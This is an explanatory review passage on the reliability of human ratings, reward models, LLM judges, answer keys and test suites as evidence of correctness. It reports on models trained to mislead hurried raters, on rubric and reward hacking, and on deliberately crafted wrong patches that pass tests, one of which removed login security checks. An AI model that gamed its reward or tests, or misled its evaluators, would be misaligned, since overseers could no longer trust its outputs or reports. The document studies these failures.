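Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), who had planned to build on this experiment, found problems in its code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the reward models for the story task were not given the story. The models scored each argument using only the question and the two possible answers, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the story.

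The model in training received the story, but the code cut it off after about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o, a stronger model, check the shortened stories, and it judged that 86–88% of them didn't contain enough to answer their questions. Without enough of the story, a model can only guess and then argue well for its guess. In the researchers' rerun of the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

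Chandna and colleagues then fixed the version that used the general reward model. They switched to a newer language model that could take in whole stories, gave the story to both models, and had the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original set-up it had stayed at about 50%.

Chandna and colleagues also tested the newer model with the story missing again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but it can't fully explain that pattern, even though they say at one point that it does. The older model or the lack of reasoning must have contributed.

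Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was deliberate. They argued that a rater with little time can't check a long story either, so a reward model without the story is a fair stand-in for that rater. They added that training software commonly cuts inputs short and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. The first argument is reasonable for the reward model, although their own evaluators had the story. It is less convincing for the model that writes the answers, because a developer who wanted correct answers would be unlikely to remove the part of the story that contains them. The original paper also described its methods as standard practice and didn't mention cutting the inputs short.

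The reanalysis reran only one of the three set-ups and involved no human evaluators. For the programs, Chandna and colleagues found that the code had cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and capped solutions at 384 tokens. This might have encouraged the dense style that evaluators struggled with, but the team didn't train a corrected version.

After the reanalysis, the evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. If the training signal doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, a model can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate, and people in a hurry will then approve more of its mistakes. Wen and colleagues observed this with real people, and the reanalysis doesn't contradict it. Their experiment doesn't show that ordinary RLHF has this effect, or how large the effect would be if it did. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human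 feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that misleading behavior has already appeared in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. The finding of a high false positive rate before RLHF also stands, since it concerns hurried readers more than the training method.

### Giving raters help

Raters may lack things other than time, and Jain and colleagues tested whether AI could supply some of them. They used 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini model. Careful raters had already labelled each sentence, and "accuracy" below means agreement with their labels.

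Ordinary raters working alone were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of several raters raised this to 80.6%. An AI system that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Giving those sentences to the raters and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

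The researchers then gave raters some of the AI's work on the difficult sentences. What they showed mattered a great deal:

- With search results and quotations but no verdict, raters did better when the AI's own verdict was right (79.3%, against 71.3% without help) and no worse when it was wrong.
- With the AI's reasoning and verdict added, raters reached about 85% when the AI was right, but they followed it into error when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.
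- With two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, each citing evidence (a simple form of debate), raters did about as well as with no help. They may have ignored both.

Using raters who had the quotations raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. A link to page 31 would have helped the footbridge rater more than a note reading "the AI is 65% confident that the answer is corrosion".

When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, who had more practice by then, unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. A measurement of raters' reliability can therefore go out of date even when the pool and the task stay the same.

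### When experts write the answer key

Even experts with plenty of time make errors, and many benchmarks rely on them for answer keys. The best-studied case is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions that specialists wrote to test the strongest models. Its keys turned out to contain many errors.

The company FutureHouse compared the chemistry and biology answers in the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam with published research and judged about 29% to be incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The paper that introduced the benchmark, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reports that experts disagreed with 15.4% of answers overall and with 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if a single dissenting expert is enough to count against an answer.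 *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found 16 faulty answers among 99 physics questions that required several steps of reasoning. These estimates needn't match, since they cover different questions and use different rules, but all of them are far higher than one would expect for an answer key written by specialists.

One reason is that the experts were less careful than "expert-written" suggests. Phan and colleagues didn't expect reviewers to verify a question's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes, which is two minutes more than the footbridge rater had.

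Another reason is that the organisers selected questions that leading models failed, and a correct response is marked as a failure when the answer key is wrong. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions and get 50 of the answers wrong. If models miss 10% of the 950 questions with correct answers, 95 of those pass the filter. Nearly all of the other 50 pass too, because a model can match a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. About a third of the finished benchmark would then have wrong answers, compared with 5% of the questions the experts wrote.

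Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole benchmark in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts reviewed each question, its answer and its explanation, several models attempted it repeatedly, and a further group of experts made the final decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions corrected only notation or an explanation, so these counts don't show how many answers were wrong. After the revisions, models' scores rose by about 7 to 10 points on the full benchmark and by 30 to 40 points on questions with a faulty text or answer. On those questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 went from 14% to 52%.

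Some of that rise may come from the audit method. The auditors used the models' attempts as evidence when they looked for errors, so they were more likely to find an error where models disagreed with the answer key than where models gave the same wrong answer. Human experts made the final decision on each change, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

One of their corrections concerns a technique for speeding up language models. A cheap "draft" model proposes the next piece of text, and the main model accepts it with probability

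$$\min\left(1, \frac{P_{\text{main}}}{P_{\text{draft}}}\right)$$

The question was how often the main model accepts a proposal if the same model plays both parts. Zhai and colleagues answered that it always accepts, because the two probabilities are equal in the algorithm. The original key gave "less than 1" because the two roles use slightly different calculations on real hardware, and rounding makes the numbers differ a little. Zhai and colleagues' answer fits a question about theory better, but the key's writer hadn't made a careless slip.

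*The Answer Is Not the Argument* describes a question about metal fatigue for which experts could defend either of two answers. The answer depends on the maximum number of load cycles one assumes. The answer key uses ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that uses it gets no credit.

Even much easier tests contain errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found two wrong answers in the key to a 28-question statistics exam for high school students. The researchers found them by rechecking every multiple-choice question that no model, or only one, had answered "correctly". This check takes little work, but it can't catch a wrong answer in the key that several models also gave.

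### What "correct according to humans" should name

"Correct according to humans" could refer to a quick judgment, a careful one, or one that people reach after others have challenged it. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, a hurried evaluator can approve an answer that QuALITY's untimed readers rejected for the same story question. Reporting either judgment as simply "what humans say" would hide the disagreement.

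Quick verdicts are useful for some purposes, such as learning which of two replies people like at first sight. But when a question has a right answer, people give up their quick verdict if a closer look contradicts it, as the footbridge rater would on reaching page 31.

A careful verdict is better but can still be wrong. The specialists behind Humanity's Last Exam were careful and worked in their own fields, but many had nobody to challenge their answers. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a workshop that built such challenges into the process. Experts who submitted hard questions had to write full solutions, and several found mistakes in their own answers while doing so. Many revised their questions, and sometimes their answers, after reading five models' replies. Contributors could also see and discuss one another's questions, which exposed more errors, some of them major.

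For factual questions, "correct according to humans" is best reserved for verdicts that have been through this kind of correction. Such verdicts are often not purely human. In both Leipzig and the audit by Zhai and colleagues, models helped people find the mistakes, and people decided what to do about them.

Even a corrected verdict can be wrong, and most training data will never receive a corrected verdict. Developers can at least record what they know about each verdict. "One rater approved this after three minutes with the report" takes little more space to store than "correct", and it would have given the footbridge user a reason to open the report.

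## Reward models and LLM judges: what a high score means

A training run requires far more judgments than people can give, so developers usually replace human raters with a reward model or an LLM judge that gives every output a score or a grade. A high score doesn't necessarily mean that the output is probably correct, though it is easy to read it that way.

### Deriving the score

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It gives each competitor $i$ a strength $p_i > 0$ and sets the chance that $i$ beats $j$ at

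$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

A competitor of strength 4 beats one of strength 1 in 80% of contests. In RLHF the competitors are two outputs for the same prompt, and an output wins if the rater prefers it. Lambert gets to the version that developers use by writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, so that the score $r_i$ can be any number, and then dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$:

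$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

Reward-model training minimizes the negative logarithm of this logistic function, which makes the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

Suppose raters compare three answers to the footbridge question. When the choice is between a long argument for corrosion and a bare "loss of insurance", 80% prefer corrosion. When it is between "loss of insurance" and "I don't know", 60% prefer insurance. Running the formula backwards, the first pair of scores must differ by $\ln(80/20)$, or about 1.4, and the second by $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.4. If we put "I don't know" at 0, we get the first column of scores:

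| Answer | Score | Score after subtracting 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrosion, with a long argument | 1.8 | −8.2 |
| Loss of insurance | 0.4 | −9.6 |
| I don't know | 0 | −10 |

The two columns fit the raters' choices equally well. Both also predict that 86% of raters would prefer the corrosion answer to "I don't know", although no rater compared those two. The false answer has the highest score, but the reward model hasn't malfunctioned, because it describes these raters' preferences accurately.

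No score in the table marks the point where answers become correct. Researchers sometimes set the zero point for convenience, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton did in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They shifted each reward model's scores so that outputs from the untrained starting model averaged 0, which means a positive score is only better than that model's average. Raters also usually compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt wouldn't change how well the reward model fits their comparisons. An arithmetic answer that scores 3 therefore isn't necessarily better than a poem that scores 1, or more likely to be correct.

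*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single reward score "has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning", and that anyone who needs a probability has to add a calibration step. Calibrating scores against correctness requires another way to determine which outputs are correct. Lambert describes a less common design, the outcome reward model, which developers train on answers labelled right or wrong so that its output estimates the chance that a final answer is right. Any errors in the labels affect this estimate, and it doesn't account for mistakes in the reasoning.

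The Bradley-Terry formula also assumes that every output has a fixed value, that each rater judges that value with a personal bias, and that the differences between biases follow a particular bell-shaped curve (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*). Under these assumptions, biases that vary from rater to rater average out, but training will treat a bias that all raters share, such as a liking for confident prose, as part of the output's value.

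Sun and colleagues add that raters typically compare each output only once, whereas the Chatbot Arena ranking drew on over 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models. A reward model therefore has to predict preferences from features of the text, and it does so even for kinds of text that no rater saw.

### Goodhart's law

An imperfect score can be useful until someone tries to raise it. Gao and colleagues quote Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

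*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a model that can give only three outputs. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the starting model produces them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% some irrelevant feature. To complete the example, suppose that the third output has this feature in full and the others lack it. The table shows how often the trained model gives each output when $\beta$, the weight of the RLHF penalty for diverging from the starting model, is 0.1 and when it is 0.02.

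| | Score | Before training | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First output (acceptability 0.9) | 0.54 | 49% | 78% | 14% |
| Second output (0.6) | 0.36 | 49% | 13% | about 0% |
| Third output (0.4) | 0.64 | 2% | 9% | 86% |
| Average score | | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Average acceptability | | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

A developer who sampled outputs before training would find a correlation of about 0.8 between score and acceptability, and would have good reason to trust the reward model. Mild optimization raises both the score and acceptability. Stronger optimization raises the score further by making the model give its worst output most of the time. Researchers call this stage overoptimization.

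Gao and colleagues measured it in 2022. Since human verdicts were too expensive, they let one large "gold" reward model stand in for people and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its preferences. They then optimized against a proxy and tracked the gold score. One method was reinforcement learning, and the other, called best-of-n, was to generate $n$ outputs and keep the one that the proxy scored highest. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, the gold score under best-of-n followed

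$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The gold score rises until $d = a/2b$ and is back where it started at twice that distance, while the proxy score keeps climbing. For reinforcement learning, $\log d$ replaces the $d$ inside the brackets. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve on values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted what happened up to 60,000.

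Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall on its own. If the proxy score is the true value plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance, then a two-point rise in the score brings a one-point rise in true value on average. Half the gain in score is noise, but more optimization still never lowers the true value on average. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different shape or something else is involved, such as the proxy failing on unusual outputs. Larger proxies and more comparisons helped. The divergence penalty gave no better results than stopping early, although they warn that this could depend on their settings.

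Later work found the same rise and fall in other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined training on preferences without a separate reward model. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fit these methods, and correcting for length didn't eliminate the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that overoptimization persists across RLHF, these direct methods, and selection among finished outputs.

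Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far developers can safely optimize with a given amount of preference data. For $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, they prove that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

and the curve fitted their experiments closely. When data is the limit, doubling the gain means quadrupling $\log M$. A developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion. Allowing more divergence without collecting more data buys nothing and risks overoptimization.

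In most of these experiments the "true" value is another model's opinion, so they show only that two evaluators disagree, and a sceptic could argue that the proxy is right. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided this problem by choosing a task with a computable answer. Their model had to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request, and a computer could list exactly which features of the request mattered. They rewarded explanations for citing enough features to settle the decision, with no penalty for extra ones. By the end of training the average reward was 0.94, but the exact measure of faithfulness had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. In one typical explanation, the model cited eight features when only three mattered. When they used the exact measure as the reward, faithfulness rose to 0.87.

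### Judges with and without the right answer

Unless the developer supplies a reference answer, an LLM judge has to know or work out whether the output is right.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, and the team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models answered them, and people marked the 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect. LLM judges then had to pick the correct response from pairs with one correct and one incorrect response. The table gives the agreement between OpenAI's GPT-4o and the human verdicts as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

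| Reference answer in the judge's prompt | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| A human expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Krumdick and colleagues found that GPT-4o was a poor judge on questions it couldn't answer, and that giving it its own answer as a reference made it, if anything, worse. Giving it an expert's answer fixed most of the problem. A much smaller model with expert references also judged more reliably than GPT-4o without them. They tested five leading reward models on the same response pairs, and the weakest LLM judge with an expert reference outperformed all five.

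The references helped because they were correct, and it mattered much less whether humans had written them. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, its human-verified answers helped judges nearly as much as the experts' references did. Judges did worse with deliberately wrong references than with none. In the existing benchmark, 15 of the 40 reference answers, all written by GPT-4, were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

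These figures probably make the expert references look slightly better than they are. The finance professionals who wrote the solutions also marked the responses, with the solutions in front of them. If a solution contained a mistake, a judge that followed it would agree with the professionals even though both were wrong.

Judging whether an output matches a trusted reference answer is sometimes hard. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, a reference answer and one response, and asked whether the response was correct. On 2,000 ordinary cases, half of them correct, the best judge was right 95.8% of the time. On 1,000 cases selected because five strong judges had split three to two, the best score was 72.6%. A judge that rejected every response would have scored 70.9% on those cases, because 709 of the responses were wrong.

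### Mistakes that judges miss

Judges tend to approve too many answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an LLM verifier that approved 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Rule-based checkers and some learned models more often err by rejecting right answers. One reward model approved only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. People can also get judges to approve responses with no content, and models sometimes learn to do the same during training. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that the judge accepted.

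An LLM judge tends to catch a much smaller share of wrong answers when a strong model wrote them than when a weak one did. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models judged one another's solutions without reference answers. The judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly every judge showed the same pattern, so the gap is probably not due only to Qwen2.5-72B being lenient toward a model from the same developer.

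Weak models contradict themselves and make slips that a judge can easily spot. Strong models' errors are harder to spot because these models make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason from it consistently. Hurried human evaluators in experiments by Wen and colleagues also had trouble spotting wrong arguments once training had removed the contradictions from them.

This makes approval weaker evidence of correctness for the strong model than for the weak one. Suppose the judge approves 95% of correct solutions from either model, and that the weak model is right half the time and the strong one 80% of the time. Approval then raises the chance that the weak model's solution is correct from 50% to about 75%, but it barely raises the strong model's, from 80% to about 82%. A user is still better off with the strong model's approved solution.

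Zhou and colleagues found the drop from 68% to 17% by comparing two different models. Gupta and Joshi describe it as happening "as the generator gets stronger", but we don't know whether a judge's performance would fall as far over the training of a single model.

Judges also reject more correct answers when the problems are hard. Zhou and colleagues found that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare their result with the answer they are judging. On hard problems, 39% of their wrongful rejections involved a mistake in the judge's own solution. This is presumably also why GPT-4o's own answers were such bad references for questions it couldn't answer.

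### Rubrics

For questions without a short reference answer, developers increasingly give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The judge decides whether the output meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. For the footbridge, a rubric might ask for a cause, evidence from the report and an account of events leading up to the closure, and the corrosion answer would get full marks.

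In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate two ways this can go wrong. The judge may give an output credit for a criterion it doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something important. They trained a small model on medical and science questions and checked the training judge against a panel of three stronger judges. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria the model had just started to earn credit for and counted how many the whole panel rejected.

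With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the model hadn't actually met rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions during training. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made similar mistakes. They approved outputs that met only half of a two-part criterion, filled in claims that the output never made, or accepted text that was on roughly the right topic but didn't meet the criterion.

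Using a better judge did not fix the rubric's flaws. Gupta and Joshi report that judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, but strong judges without it preferred the original model on 78% of prompts. Training had made the answers more complete but less factually accurate. The rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of particular content, so a model could raise its score by writing more, including more false statements.

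Models don't exploit every weakness in a judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gupta and Joshi planted eight biases in judges, so they knew what each score would have been without the bias. Models began exploiting six of the biases after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two.

### Is a cheap judge good enough?

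Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), however, argue in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* that training can work even when the judge makes many errors. They trained small models on medical, legal and financial questions with rubrics, using up to twelve judges. They used three leading models as reference judges, or "golden verifiers", to measure both the accuracy of each training judge and the quality of the trained models.

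More accurate judges didn't always produce better models. One cheap judge, Google's Gemma 4 26B, came within 0.01 of the best judge's result on average, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score. Grading 1,000 medical tasks with it cost about $0.45, compared with $133 for the golden verifier, Claude Opus 4.6. An even cheaper option sometimes did noticeably worse, achieving only 46% of the possible improvement on one set of medical questions. Very weak judges could leave a model worse than before training.

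These results conflict less with those of Mahmoud and colleagues than the title suggests, because a cheap judge can still be capable, as Gemma 4 26B, a recent model, is. Plesner and colleagues also chose it after seeing the trained models' scores, and they never trained a model with a golden verifier, so nobody knows how much better such a model would have done.

The meaning of "good enough" here depends on the golden verifiers. Plesner and colleagues state that agreement with one "does not establish ground-truth correctness". They rank the golden verifiers below an unattainable oracle that would always return the true verdict. Two human experts checked 50 of Opus's verdicts and found no errors. This is reassuring, but a judge with a 3% error rate would still have about a one-in-five chance of making no errors in 50 verdicts.

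A more serious worry is that a golden verifier may miss the same errors as the training judge. Gupta and Joshi mention a study in which models trained against reasoning judges learned to write outputs that also fooled the gold judge. The golden verifiers also graded the trained models by rubric. If training had made answers more complete but less accurate, as it did in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, a rubric that didn't cover accuracy would have recorded an improvement. The evidence supports using a cheap judge to save money where an expensive one would give similar verdicts, but it doesn't show how often either judge is right.

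### Could a score make an output correct?

Developers treat a reward model's score as evidence of correctness. They stop training when answers get worse, even if the score is still rising. If the score made outputs correct, stopping then would be a mistake, and overoptimization would be impossible, because the highest-scoring output would be the most correct by definition.

Even in matters of taste, a reward model is one step further from the user than a hired rater is. The rater estimates what the user would enjoy, and the reward model estimates what such raters would choose. If the raters prefer a poem that the reward model scored lower, its estimate of their choice was wrong.

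An LLM judge given a reference answer only has to decide whether an output matches it, but its verdict can still be mistaken. In the hard cases of *VerifyBench*, judges given the same reference disagreed about whether a response was correct, so some of them must have been wrong.

A developer could still stipulate that an output is correct if a certain reward model scores it above 5. The score would then determine whether the output is correct, much as the scorer's ruling determines the score in Hart's game of scorer's discretion. But adding 10 to every score would put many more outputs above 5 without changing the reward model's predictions, so the developer needs a reason for choosing 5. If the reason is that people checked a sample and found that most outputs scoring above 5 were right, then the score is evidence of correctness, and an output that scores 6 can still be wrong.

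## Answer keys and test suites: what a pass shows

Answer checkers and test suites return only pass or fail, so they need no cut-off score. What a pass shows still depends on the checker's rules for matching answers or the inputs the tests cover.

### Is 1/2 the same answer as 0.5?

Suppose the stored answer is 0.5 and a model ends its working with "so the answer is 1/2". The checker must find the answer in the text (extraction), strip things like spaces and dollar signs (normalization), and then test whether what is left equals the stored answer (equivalence testing).

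Ray tested extraction with a deliberately weak checker that accepts a response as soon as the stored number appears anywhere in it. The checker passed 83% of a set of wrong answers designed to exploit it. Requiring the model to mark its final answer cut the pass rate to 23%.

Equivalence testing is harder than it sounds. The table shows how two simple tests treat four answers when the stored answer is 0.5.

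| Model's answer | Is the text identical? | Is the number within 0.01%? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 1/2 | No | Yes, if the checker can read fractions |
| 0.5. (with a full stop) | No | Possibly no verdict, because "0.5." isn't a number |
| 0.49996 | No | Yes |

Developers deal with such cases by writing long lists of rules. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) points out that even careful lists miss some equivalent answers, such as 0.5π and 90°, which are the same angle. The right rule can also depend on the question. For example, 2/4 equals 1/2 but is a wrong answer to "simplify 4/8 fully".

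Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured how often checkers reject equivalent answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a space or a full stop, so any rejection is a mistake and nobody has to judge individual cases. Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of them were the same software library with different settings, and they disagreed about half the time. With the library's default settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures.

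Real models produce some of these rewrites more often than others, so these rates don't measure how many right answers a checker rejects in practice. *TinyV* (2025) examined real responses to a large set of mathematics problems and found that 38.5% of the 226,000 responses a rule-based checker had rejected were right.

The share of a checker's rejections that are mistakes depends on how good the model is, as well as on the checker's false negative rate. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and a checker rejects all 100 wrong answers along with 7% of the right ones, then 63 of its 163 rejections are mistakes, or 39%. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements in which rule-based checkers rejected 7–14% of right answers in mathematics and 42–65% in general science. At least 99% of the mathematics answers they passed were right, so a pass from these checkers is much better evidence that an answer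 is right than a rejection is that it's wrong.

But some answer checkers accept wrong answers. One of the four in Xin's audit accepts any number within 0.01% of the stored answer. When an answer was off by one, this checker rejected it if the stored answer was below 10,000 and accepted it otherwise. Answering 10,001 instead of 10,000 may be good enough for a distance in metres, but it is wrong for the number of ways to seat some guests.

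### What the tests leave open

A test suite has a different weakness, which this short program illustrates. It should return the largest number in a list:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

It gives the right result for [3, 1, 2], [5] and [0, 7, 7], so it passes a suite made of those three tests. For [−4, −2] it returns 0, which isn't in the list.

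Adding a test with negative numbers would catch this mistake, but a suite can't catch every mistake unless it tests every possible input. If someone changed a correct program to return a wrong answer for one untested input, it would still pass. Even a function of two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, which is too many to test.

Testing works as well as it does because most mistakes affect many inputs. If a program is wrong on a share $e$ of inputs, and someone picks $k$ test inputs at random, the chance that it passes every test is

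$$(1-e)^k$$

A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes three random tests 97% of the time and a hundred random tests 37% of the time. A good tester can catch more errors than random testing would by trying awkward inputs, such as an empty list. The percentages also assume that nobody wrote the program with the tests in mind. That assumption is weaker under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model for passing the tests.

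### Wrong patches that pass

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads an issue, which is a report of a bug or missing feature, and writes a patch that changes the project's code. The patch passes if the project's tests pass.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a language model to write patches that pass the tests without solving the problem. The first version, in June, reported that such patches passed on 14 of 49 tasks (28.6%) in one benchmark. Later papers cite a range of 25–28.5% for this benchmark and a second one, R2E-Gym. A November revision lowered the first benchmark's count to 11 tasks (22.4%), because on the other three the only "wrong" patches that passed were the project's own fix. The revised count for R2E-Gym is between two and four of 16 tasks.

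In the revision, a stronger model was also used as the attacker, and that model found passing wrong patches for 57.8% of the same tasks on average. Both percentages depend on the attacker as well as the tests, since a better attacker finds more of the tests' gaps. They also count as wrong any passing patch that behaves differently from the official fix on some input, though a different fix can be legitimate. Counting only differences on inputs that the issue mentions lowers the figures to 8.2% and 21.8%. Some of the patches are plainly not fixes, such as one that changes the program's behaviour only for the exact file names in the test.

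The share of wrong patches is lower among ordinary submissions than in these figures, which reflect what the tests permit when a model is trying to cheat. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reports two earlier audits. In one, 12.75% of a single system's patches were wrong but passed, and in the other, 7.8% of passing patches from three systems were wrong. Rajan also examined 873 passing solutions from a dataset that developers had used to train a coding model. A language model judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes, and at least one of two reviewing models judged 10.5% to be wrong. One of the solutions flagged as wrong removed security checks from a login service. No person confirmed these judgments, but the rates are close to those in the earlier audits.

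Adding tests can introduce the opposite error, rejecting correct code. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block the wrong patches, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result also rejected the official fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* found both faults in another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Some tests rejected working code because they required details the instructions never mentioned, while others checked too little. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark. The maintainers then spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing tasks, but Rajan still found wrong patches that passed for 23 of 100 tasks in the repaired version.

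### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Project maintainers judge a patch on more than whether it passes the tests. Four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing patches, even after an adjustment for how strict they were.

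That adjustment was large because the maintainers also rejected about a third of the human patches that the projects had accepted. They rejected AI patches for bugs and damage to other parts of the program, which are failures of correctness on almost any definition, but also for untidy code, which can work perfectly. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and couldn't respond to comments, so newer models given some feedback may do much better.

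*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) calls passing the tests a necessary first step but not a complete basis for evaluating a patch. Passing is necessary only if the tests are fair, because a patch that fails one of the overly strict tests OpenAI found may still be acceptable to a maintainer.

### How errors weaken the training signal

When a developer trains on a verifier's verdicts, its errors affect what the model learns. Suppose the verifier passes wrong outputs with probability $a$ and rejects right outputs with probability $b$. With rewards of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the expected rewards are

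$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward} \mid \text{wrong}] = a, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{reward} \mid \text{right}] = 1-b$$

Since training compares outputs for the same prompt, what matters is the difference between these two:

$$J = (1-b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

Suppose $a = 0.1$, $b = 0.2$, and 30% of the model's outputs are right. A wrong output earns 0.1 on average and a right one 0.8, so $J$ is 0.7. The average reward is 0.31, so a right output earns 0.49 more than average and a wrong one 0.21 less. Under a perfect verifier, which gives 1 to right outputs and 0 to wrong ones, these differences would be 0.70 and 0.30. The verifier's errors therefore reduce both differences to 70% of what they would otherwise be.

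GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors change. The change hardly matters when 30% of outputs are right, but when 95% are right, the gap between right and wrong outputs shrinks to about 36% of its error-free size. The last few improvements are therefore especially slow.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out how verifier errors affect a whole training run. If $J$ is positive, errors change how fast the model learns, but it eventually gets as good as it would have with a perfect verifier. If $J$ is zero, as with a verifier that judges at random, the model learns nothing. If $J$ is negative, wrong outputs come to dominate. In their experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors, training switched from improving the model to making it worse at $J = 0$, as predicted.

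Models can learn from very unreliable rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes $J$ only 0.2. The model's score on a mathematics benchmark still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when no rewards were reversed. But another model collapsed with only 30% reversed, which $J$ alone doesn't explain. Real training runs end after a limited time, so slower learning can also mean a worse final model.

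### Errors that a model can learn to use

The formula assumes that every wrong output has the same chance of passing. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call such errors random, meaning that they depend only on whether an output is right. Systematic errors also depend on the question or on features of the output, such as its format. Most of the errors described so far are systematic. A checker that can't read "0.5." fails on it every time, and the three-test suite passes the faulty `largest` program every time.

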